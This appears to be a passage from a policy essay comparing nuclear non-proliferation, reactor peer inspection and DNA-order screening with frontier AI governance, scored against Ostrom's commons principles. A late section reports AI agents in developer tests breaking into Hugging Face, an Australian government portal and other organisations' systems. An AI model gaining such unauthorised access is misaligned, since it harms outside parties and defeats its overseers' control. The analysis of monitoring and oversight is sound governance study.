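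A central authority would reduce a decisive risk only by changing one of these properties. It might close dangerous laboratories, require longer tests before an experiment, or gain access to places that national inspectors cannot enter. If it replaced ten groups of inspectors with one but left the laboratories doing the same work, an accident in any of them could still harm everyone.

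## Has a sudden catastrophic danger ever been governed without a central authority?

Nuclear weapons and nuclear reactors can both do enormous harm in a single event, and no world government controls either. Since the 1960s, governments have tried to limit the spread of the weapons through treaties, inspections and pressure on one another. The companies that run American reactors began inspecting each other's plants after a serious accident in 1979. Writers on AI often suggest copying these arrangements. Both have a better record than many people expected, but much of the enforcement of weapons limits came from a few powerful states, and a national regulator backed up the reactor companies' inspections.

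### How states limit the spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, treats states unequally. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire any, accepts inspections, and keeps the right to civilian nuclear power. Almost every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Any member may leave on three months' notice.

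Several bodies and groups of states share the work of enforcement:

| Layer | What it does | What it can do about a violator |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use | Report the state to the UN Security Council |
| UN Security Council | Decides how to respond | Impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it |
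| Nuclear Suppliers Group (48 exporting states) | Sets conditions for selling nuclear equipment | Refuse to sell |
| Alliances | Protect states that have no nuclear weapons | Threaten to withdraw protection |
| Agreements between two states | Limit arsenals, or let neighbours inspect each other | Retaliate or end the agreement |

Inspection is possible because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one weapon. Its inspectors measure a plant's material, compare it with the operator's records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. These checks work only at sites the inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it close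 to buildings they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it.

The arrangement between Argentina and Brazil is the closest to that of Ostrom's irrigators. The countries had competing nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency under which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. As with the Valencian farmer waiting at his gate, the side that checks is the one with most to lose if the other cheats. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

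### What the system has achieved

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

The comparison with Kennedy's figure makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was. He was describing what might happen if governments did nothing, and he may have overestimated how many of them wanted such an expensive weapon. A state with no interest in the bomb could also join while giving up little, so wide membership doesn't show that the treaty changed many decisions.

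The failures are easier to trace. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Later the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network that the exporters' rules did not stop. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments learned from these mistakes, much as Ostrom would have expected, but neither India nor North Korea gave up its weapons.

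Iran shows how uneven enforcement can be. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The Security Council authorised neither attack. Israel itself has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty.

Members of the treaty meet about every five years to review it. According to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), the final document requires unanimous approval, and members last agreed on one in 2010. Scharpf saw the same trap of shared vetoes in the European Community. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the latest conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, Iran, just as disputes over other regions had blocked agreement at the previous two. Negotiators had already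 weakened the text. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they had removed a mention of Iran's non-compliance, all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which had limited the two largest arsenals until it expired in February.

The treaty remains in force without a final document, and inspections continue. But the nuclear-armed states are moving away from disarmament. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total is still falling slowly as states dismantle old warheads, but the number in military stockpiles, ready for potential use, rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), the online summary of the same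 research, estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert.

### Many centres or a few great powers?

Power in this system is extremely concentrated in practice, although the system looks polycentric on paper. The United States and Russia own about 83 per cent of the world's warheads, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*. The five states that may keep their weapons under the treaty are also the five with a veto in the Security Council, so the council cannot punish any of them.

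The most effective sanctions have often come from a single country. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan both took steps towards a nuclear bomb, and both backed down after American officials made clear that they risked losing the US protection they depended on. In the compliance condition, the value of future cooperation, V, was very large for these allies. North Korea had little trade with the West to lose, and its neighbour China did not want the regime to collapse. Other countries knew a great deal about North Korea's programme, so the chance of detection, p, was high, but V and the sanction, S, were too small to deter it.

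Great-power dominance explains only part of this record. The United States and its rivals failed to stop four states from building nuclear weapons, and they could hardly have forced nearly all the others to admit inspectors. Neutral Sweden gave up a serious weapons programme largely because of domestic debate. Argentina and Brazil built their joint agency after both had returned to civilian rule, not on orders from Washington. The system is best described as an oligarchy with some polycentric features, in which a few strong states decide which violations matter and smaller states do much of the monitoring and account for most of the compliance.

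This arrangement is still not a Leviathan, because nobody can discipline the nuclear-armed states. The treaty limits how many governments have nuclear weapons, but whether those governments use them depends mostly on fear of retaliation and on restraint inside each country. Restraint could fail in any one of these states, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

Some failures came close to catastrophe. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An American weapons engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a major disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Inspectors and treaties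 played no part in either outcome.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a simple calculation that assumes the same chance of nuclear war every year shows how little this proves.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 80 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would have had nearly an even chance of avoiding one for eighty years, but would more likely than not suffer one in the coming century. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore good evidence against an annual risk of 5 or 10 per cent, but they could reflect either a fairly safe arrangement or good luck under a dangerous one.

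### How reactor operators came to inspect each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned the public against nuclear power in general, and other companies suffered for a mistake they had not made. The title of Rees's 1994 history of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their predicament. The companies responded within the year by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating or building an American reactor had joined by the end of 1980.

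The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO then inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other companies for that inspection only. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

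Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40 per cent of sites had that grade, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4.

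INPO did not show its grades to outsiders, because it believed that staff would speak more frankly if their words stayed private. But it told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when it found serious problems at a plant. The industry's own insurance company could see the grades, and it charged highly rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably have lost its cover.

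Like Ostrom's lasting commons, the scheme has clear membership, monitoring by users, and penalties that rise from an awkward meeting to higher insurance premiums and finally closure. The companies' shared resource is public tolerance of nuclear power, which one bad accident could use up for everyone.

### The regulator behind the scheme

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that federal authority helped make INPO's scheme work. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, not federal authority. Marvin Fertel, the head of the industry's policy organisation, said in the article that INPO helps make sure no company does anything to hurt the rest.

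INPO found pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom in December 1984, according to the oil spill commission, and inspectors reported employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, met with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and wrote increasingly stern letters, but none of this worked. The regulator, the NRC, was also slow. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records that an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985 and that the agency charged no violation. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down on 31 March 1987.

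INPO's influence was greatest after that order. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart, so it submitted a recovery plan. INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Other companies took note. But peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, and it succeeded only once the state had closed the plant and could keep it closed. In the compliance condition, INPO had raised p a great deal while S remained small.

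The regulator, the NRC, needed INPO too. According to an article in an American Nuclear Society journal, the NRC had long held that it should regulate plants and not people, because interfering in a company's management would weaken the company's sense of responsibility for safety. Through INPO, executives from other companies could criticise a company's management without raising the same objection. Users of the groundwater basins near Los Angeles similarly wrote and ran their own arrangement, with a court ready to enforce it.

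### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examined unplanned outages at 47 plants that were already running before the accident. Most of these outages begin with a scram, an emergency shutdown that puts great stress on the equipment and can set off further failures. The average operating time between outages of any kind rose from 26 days in 1976–1979 to 33 in 1980–1985 and 53 in 1986–1991.

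A longer stretch could simply reflect a different maintenance schedule, so they separately estimated the risk of an unplanned outage, allowing for the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. Most of the improvement came after 1985 and was concentrated in the plants that had been worst before the accident. Most of the others showed no significant change. This is roughly what one would expect if inspectors and fellow executives had focused on poor performers. However, some plants may have had high rates in the late 1970s partly through bad luck, and their figures would then have improved somewhat anyway.

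INPO's share of the credit is much harder to determine. The NRC reformed itself during the same years. It redesigned control rooms, demanded more training, inspected more often and kept several unsafe plants closed for years. David and colleagues describe the NRC as leading the whole effort. Every operator joined INPO almost at once, which left no American companies outside it for comparison. Both bodies probably contributed to improvements in training. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

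Later figures have the same limitation. Reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 per cent by 2010, but a plant's owner has a commercial reason to keep it running whether or not anyone inspects it. NRC figures show almost no significant reactor events per year for more than 25 years, but INPO writes in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, and that the industry is having difficulty meeting its plan to halve the number of consequential events.

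Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Lochbaum (2008) pointed out that INPO's standards are meant to be higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum has already fallen below INPO's. If INPO's enforcement had worked, it would have corrected the decline before the plant broke the law.

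Luck may have played a part here as well. American reactors have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. If the true risk were 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, or one meltdown every 15 years on average across around 100 reactors, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of such a run. A risk that high is therefore unlikely, but we can only say so because the record contains thousands of separate trials, and there is no comparable record for nuclear war.

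Peer inspection also exists internationally, but the evidence for it there is weaker. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges similar reviews in other countries. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami destroyed three of the plant's reactor cores in 2011. The association had no regulator of its own to call on, and Japan's regulator was widely thought too close to the industry.

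It is not yet clear whether the American arrangement will include new reactor companies. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Several of the others said they might join. An adviser to one, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chair justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture developed under a regulator that inspected closely, and some of the new companies have not yet agreed to be part of it.

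### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, but with far more customers. A researcher sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Someone could use this service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium says its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

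The remaining 20 per cent matter more than their share suggests, because a buyer whom one company refuses can try another. This makes screening close to a weakest-link good. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut its competitors. Widespread screening will stop careless buyers and amateurs, but a determined buyer has to find only one supplier that doesn't screen.

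Companies that do screen orders still miss some dangerous ones. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with FBI approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. The industry replied that the order came from a legitimate organisation that companies could reasonably trust. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that common screening software failed to recognise many of them. The software's makers issued updates, but the updated programs still missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work. When many companies use the same few programs, one flaw can let a dangerous order past most of those companies.

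Governments have begun to move from voluntary to compulsory screening of DNA orders. In 2024 the United States told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 called for a stricter version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law to require screening across the EU, and early in 2026 two US senators introduced a bill with the same aim. Within its territory, a law would remove the price advantage of companies that don't screen, but buyers could still order from abroad. Some laboratories also own machines that print short pieces of DNA, which leaves no order to check.

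No one is known to have carried out an attack with DNA bought this way. That could mean screening deters people, or that hardly anyone with the skill to build a virus has wanted to attack anyone.

### The conditions behind the better records

The three cases differ in how well they meet four conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | American reactors | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Nine armed states, and perhaps a few dozen able to build a bomb | INPO has 22 members | Many suppliers and a great many customers |
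| Inputs that others can track | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Fixed, licensed sites | Orders to suppliers, but not DNA made in the buyer's laboratory |
| A common stake in each member's conduct | Strong against newcomers, weaker among the armed states | Strong, since one accident hurts every company | Moderate, since a disaster would bring strict laws |
| A state able to punish | A few great powers, when they choose to | The NRC | Only where governments make screening compulsory |

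American reactors meet all four conditions and have the best-supported record, but the state's role makes them a poor example of governing without a central authority. Non-proliferation meets the first two conditions reasonably well and the fourth only when it suits the great powers. DNA screening is weakest on the first. Laws alone can't change that, because cheaper equipment keeps increasing the number of people who could cause harm.

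A common stake is not enough by itself. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, began a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The oil spill commission cites this programme as a warning. There were only a handful of these banks, they employed the leading experts, and the failure of one could bring down the others. They still misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies also avoided federal regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, by offering a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Some nuclear power companies had as much to lose from one another's mistakes, but they also had a regulator that could close their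 plants.

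## Who governs advanced AI now, and how does this compare with Ostrom's principles?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to do tasks such as writing computer code. Most of these models are private products that the companies, called frontier developers, own and charge people to use, but the danger is shared. Somebody could use a model to help make a biological weapon, or a company could lose control of a system that acts by itself. Either could harm people who never dealt with the company responsible.

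### Is AI risk a commons?

The case for calling advanced AI a commons rests on two shared resources that developers deplete. One is the safety of everyone exposed to the risks, which each risky release reduces a little. The other is the time researchers have to learn how to test and control new kinds of models, which takes months or years. A developer that speeds up pushes its rivals to do the same, and all of them then have less time for this work.

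Suppose each of three developers can gain 10 by working faster, and each one that does so adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which every developer would lose 300. A developer that speeds up expects to lose 6 from the risk it adds, so it comes out 4 ahead. If all three speed up, each gains 10 but expects to lose 18, so all of them are worse off, as the herders are when they all overgraze their meadow.

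Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race between three AI laboratories. In the model, the laboratories get through the period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. Neither the prize for leading nor the shared danger alone is enough to explain this speed. Gan calls the model illustrative, so the figures indicate how strong the incentive to race could be and are not a forecast.

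The comparison with herders works less well when most of the loss falls on outsiders. If speeding up earned each developer 20 instead of 10, each of the three would end up 2 better off by racing and would have no reason to agree on restraint, however much a disaster would harm the rest of the world. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares a race to cut corners on safety with industrial pollution, and contrasts both with a price war. Companies in a price war also have a collective action problem, but the public would not want them to solve it, because their customers benefit from it.

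People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said that the industry's warnings about human extinction could be part of its marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that believes its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. This disagreement makes it harder to agree on limits, as it would for herders who disagreed about whether their grass was growing back.

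Some writers instead use "AI commons" to mean the resources that go into AI, such as training data, computing power and the models themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's principles to these resources, and one of its cases is a cooperative whose members own and manage their data together. Such resources are closer to Ostrom's fisheries than the risk of catastrophe is. But governing them as a commons mainly addresses who controls and benefits from AI, and a community that governs its data very fairly could still release a dangerous model.

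The label therefore describes the developers' relations with one another reasonably well, but it hides how little say everyone else has in the risks the developers take. A primer by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, listed government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation as possible solutions to AI's collective action problems. All three existed to some degree by the end of 2026.

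### Who can compel developers to do anything?

Many bodies have a role in governing AI, but few can force a developer to act.

| Body | Duty or promise? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Legal duty | Demand documents, test models, restrict access to the EU market, and fine developers |
| California | Legal duty | Require published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
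| New York | Legal duty from January 2027 | Much the same, with higher fines for repeated violations |
| US federal agencies | Legal duty under general laws | Demand testimony and documents, and prosecute fraud or hacking |
| White House accord | Promise | Record six companies' commitments on internal controls and audits |
| US-China dialogue | Promise | Hold talks and set up a channel for incidents |
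| Government testing institutes | Mostly voluntary | Test models that developers let them examine |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Neither | Publish assessments and bring governments together |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Promise | Help its members share information about safety |
| Developers' own safety policies | Promise, partly enforceable in California | Set tests and safeguards for each company's models |
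| Outside evaluators | Mixed | Test models with the access that developers give them |
| Insurers | Contract | Set conditions for cover |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that pose what the law calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. They can use the voluntary code of practice published in 2025 to show that they comply, but the duties also bind companies that don't sign it.

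California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes some promises legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety plan and can be fined for breaking it, but it can rewrite the plan if it publishes and explains the change. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois has also legislated on frontier models.

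The federal government has relied mostly on promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine models before release. In September he and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism.

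General laws still apply to AI and can cover conduct that no AI law does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Justice Department has also formed a task force to coordinate its AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the department's memorandum focuses mostly on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and its main aims do not include the safety of developers' own work.

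### How the system scores

The scores below are judgments, and somebody who puts more trust in the latest promises would raise a few of them.

| Ostrom's principle | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Weak | Anyone can download some capable models, and most agreements cover only some developers |
| 2. Rules that fit, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Partial | Duties rise with a model's capability, but careful developers pay for protection that everyone enjoys |
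| 3. A say in the rules | Partial | Developers help shape the rules, but most people exposed to the risk do not |
| 4. Accountable monitors | Weak | Regulators and auditors rely heavily on what developers tell them |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Partial | The EU has a full range of penalties, but has barely begun to use it |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | Weak | No forum exists for disputes over safety between developers or between states |
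| 7. Recognition of the right to organise | Fairly good | Governments encourage self-regulation, though competition law may limit it |
| 8. Nested institutions | Partial | Many layers exist, but few of them work together |

This pattern is unfavourable because AI governance is weak on accountable monitors and clear boundaries, two of the features that Cox and colleagues linked most strongly to success. It does best on the right to organise, which most of the failed commons they studied also had. We cannot predict what will happen with AI from evidence on mostly small commons, but that evidence gives no reason to expect that the strengths of AI governance will make up for its weaknesses.

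### Boundaries that a download can cross

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, nobody can keep users out the way Törbel could keep strangers off its pasture. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model without permission, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Garrido-Merchán calls this genuine open access but points out that it does not by itself determine who governs the data and computing power behind the model. In Ostrom's terms, an open-weight model resembles the open pasture in Hardin's story more than a governed commons.

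Open weights also have benefits. They let independent researchers study a model, and they keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Garrido-Merchán cites 2024 work in which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found only weak evidence that open models added much to the most commonly cited risks of misuse. Those models were much less capable than the best ones of 2026, so the finding does not settle how dangerous a future release would be.

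The EU draws its boundary around the market and the model's capability. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an open licence does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk, and the Commission's August requests for information also went to Chinese companies. A foreign developer therefore has to follow European rules if it wants European customers. But a model that a company uses only internally may never reach the market. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that these internal systems are among the least governed, although companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

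The White House accord has a much narrower boundary. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so it covers no Chinese developers and only some American ones. Developers outside the accord can benefit from any public trust the six earn, without having to pay for the audits.

New entrants make restraint harder even if they are careful. In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each of them race harder, provided that the industry's total danger depends on the amount of research effort and not on the number of companies. Tracking computing power is the most promising way to monitor them. According to Garrido-Merchán's summary, Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that advanced chips can be detected and counted, that sellers can withhold them, and that only a few firms can make them. Chips share some of these traits with enriched uranium.

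The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, largely to keep its technological lead. It has allowed some sales under licence, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions allegations that other chips were smuggled. Because the United States uses these controls against a rival, they are unlikely to become a membership rule that both countries accept as fair.

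### Rules that fit, and who helps to write them

Tying duties to capability is a sensible way to fit rules to the technology, since a small model that sorts photographs doesn't need the same tests as one that can break into computers. The second half of Ostrom's principle, that benefits should match contributions, is less well met. A developer that delays a model for three months of extra testing bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit of avoiding an accident that would discredit the industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this leads companies to spend too little on safety even when they all recognise that they would gain from spending more.

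Insurance could correct some of this, as it did for nuclear reactors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests making AI companies collectively liable for whatever losses remain after a catastrophe, so that each has a financial reason to care about the others' conduct. It also argues that compulsory insurance might raise the industry's profits by helping it avoid an accident like Three Mile Island. But insurers have long experience with reactors and nothing comparable to help them price an AI catastrophe.

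Developers already have a considerable say in the rules. Their executives met with Trump before signing the accord, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories of the EU's code, which independent experts wrote after consulting many groups. Other people have less influence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's advisory forum on AI elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other to represent non-commercial ones. It also cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. People in most other countries have no comparable influence over developers in California or Beijing, though a serious accident could affect them too.

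### Who noticed when AI agents broke the rules?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts of it. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

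The victim made the first case public, and months passed before the public learned of the second group. In Valencia, the farmer waiting at the next gate would have noticed within minutes. The technology explains some of the difference, because a company may run a very large number of agents at once and they work faster than a person can follow. The developers did investigate and publish their findings, and OpenAI let outside evaluators examine the July attack, but a company that wanted to hide such an incident could have done much less.

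The regulator also had incomplete information. Virkkunen told journalists in November that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that companies had filed the incident reports that EU law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, so it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. A duty to report helps the regulator detect an incident only if the developer detects it first.

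Independence is another problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The groups campaign for stricter enforcement, and the organisation behind Uuk's newsletter has similar aims, but the Commission's difficulty in counting incidents supports their point.

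American regulators know less. Mehta notes that neither the government's AI testing centre nor the agency that controls technology exports has the authority to make developers report incidents or to punish them. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force will consider whether to require such reports by law, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The problem extends beyond the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most did better at setting up institutions than at verifying what developers do. Public documents may omit confidential arrangements, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

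The accord's outside auditors may help, but each company will choose and pay its own, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Ostrom's monitors answered to the people who would suffer from cheating. Accountants have the same conflict of interest as the accord's auditors, and law and professional standards only partly limit it. The AI industry also has nothing like INPO's peer inspections of reactors. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's released models, but only as a trial.

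Anthropic made a stronger promise in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company committed to having evaluators from outside organisations work inside it. ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match this. These evaluators could see internal models, which existing rules hardly cover. How useful they are will depend on whether they can examine whatever they choose and publish their concerns without the company's permission. Until a law or contract guarantees these conditions, a developer can withdraw access when it becomes inconvenient.

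### Sanctions that start small and may stay small

European law provides something close to Ostrom's graduated sanctions. The Commission can begin with a request for information, then test the model, restrict it or take it off the market, and impose a fine. It sent its first requests in late August 2026 (24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set asked developers of advanced models about safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

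By late November the Commission was still collecting information about the incidents. This is a reasonable start, since a regulator that fines a company before understanding what happened may punish the wrong conduct. The signatories of the open letter want the Commission to be ready to take all the remaining steps, but developers can't yet know whether it will take them.

The later steps matter because the threat of losing the European market can deter a developer even when the fine would not, provided that the developer believes the threat. Suppose a developer earns €50 billion a year and could gain €5 billion by skipping a safety test, with a 50 per cent chance that the Commission finds out. The largest fine is €1.5 billion, so the developer expects to lose only €0.75 billion and skips the test. If the Commission would also restrict the model in Europe, costing the developer another €10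 billion, the expected loss rises to €5.75 billion and the test becomes worthwhile.

Fines under the American state laws are much smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost such a company at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. New York's fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, which follows Ostrom's principle almost exactly. Small fines were enough in Castellón, but they are less likely to work on a company that expects few violations to be detected and could win a large market by moving first.

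Developers have even less power over one another. None can fine a rival, and the accord leaves each board to correct its own company's failures. Garrido-Merchán mentions research by Lennart Heim and colleagues on companies that rent out computing power. These companies could verify what their customers do and cut off those that break the rules. Cutting off a customer would be a severe penalty, with few milder ones to try first. The providers would also lose large customers by imposing it, and some of them develop frontier models themselves.

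### No Thursday court for AI

Ordinary courts can hear many disputes about AI. A company can sue if another firm's AI agents damage its systems, and a developer can challenge a regulator's fine. But if one developer accuses another of training a dangerous model without the agreed tests, the accord names nobody to hear the complaint and decide it quickly. The accuser could go to the press, whose readers may suspect it of attacking a competitor, or slow down alone and lose customers.

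Disputes between states are more dangerous. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal. Australia and the United States are allies, and each could readily believe the other meant no harm. But Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the newspaper, pointed out that nobody knows how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

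The United States and China took a first step at the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*, but the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to a regular dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the November summit, it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would respond on each side.

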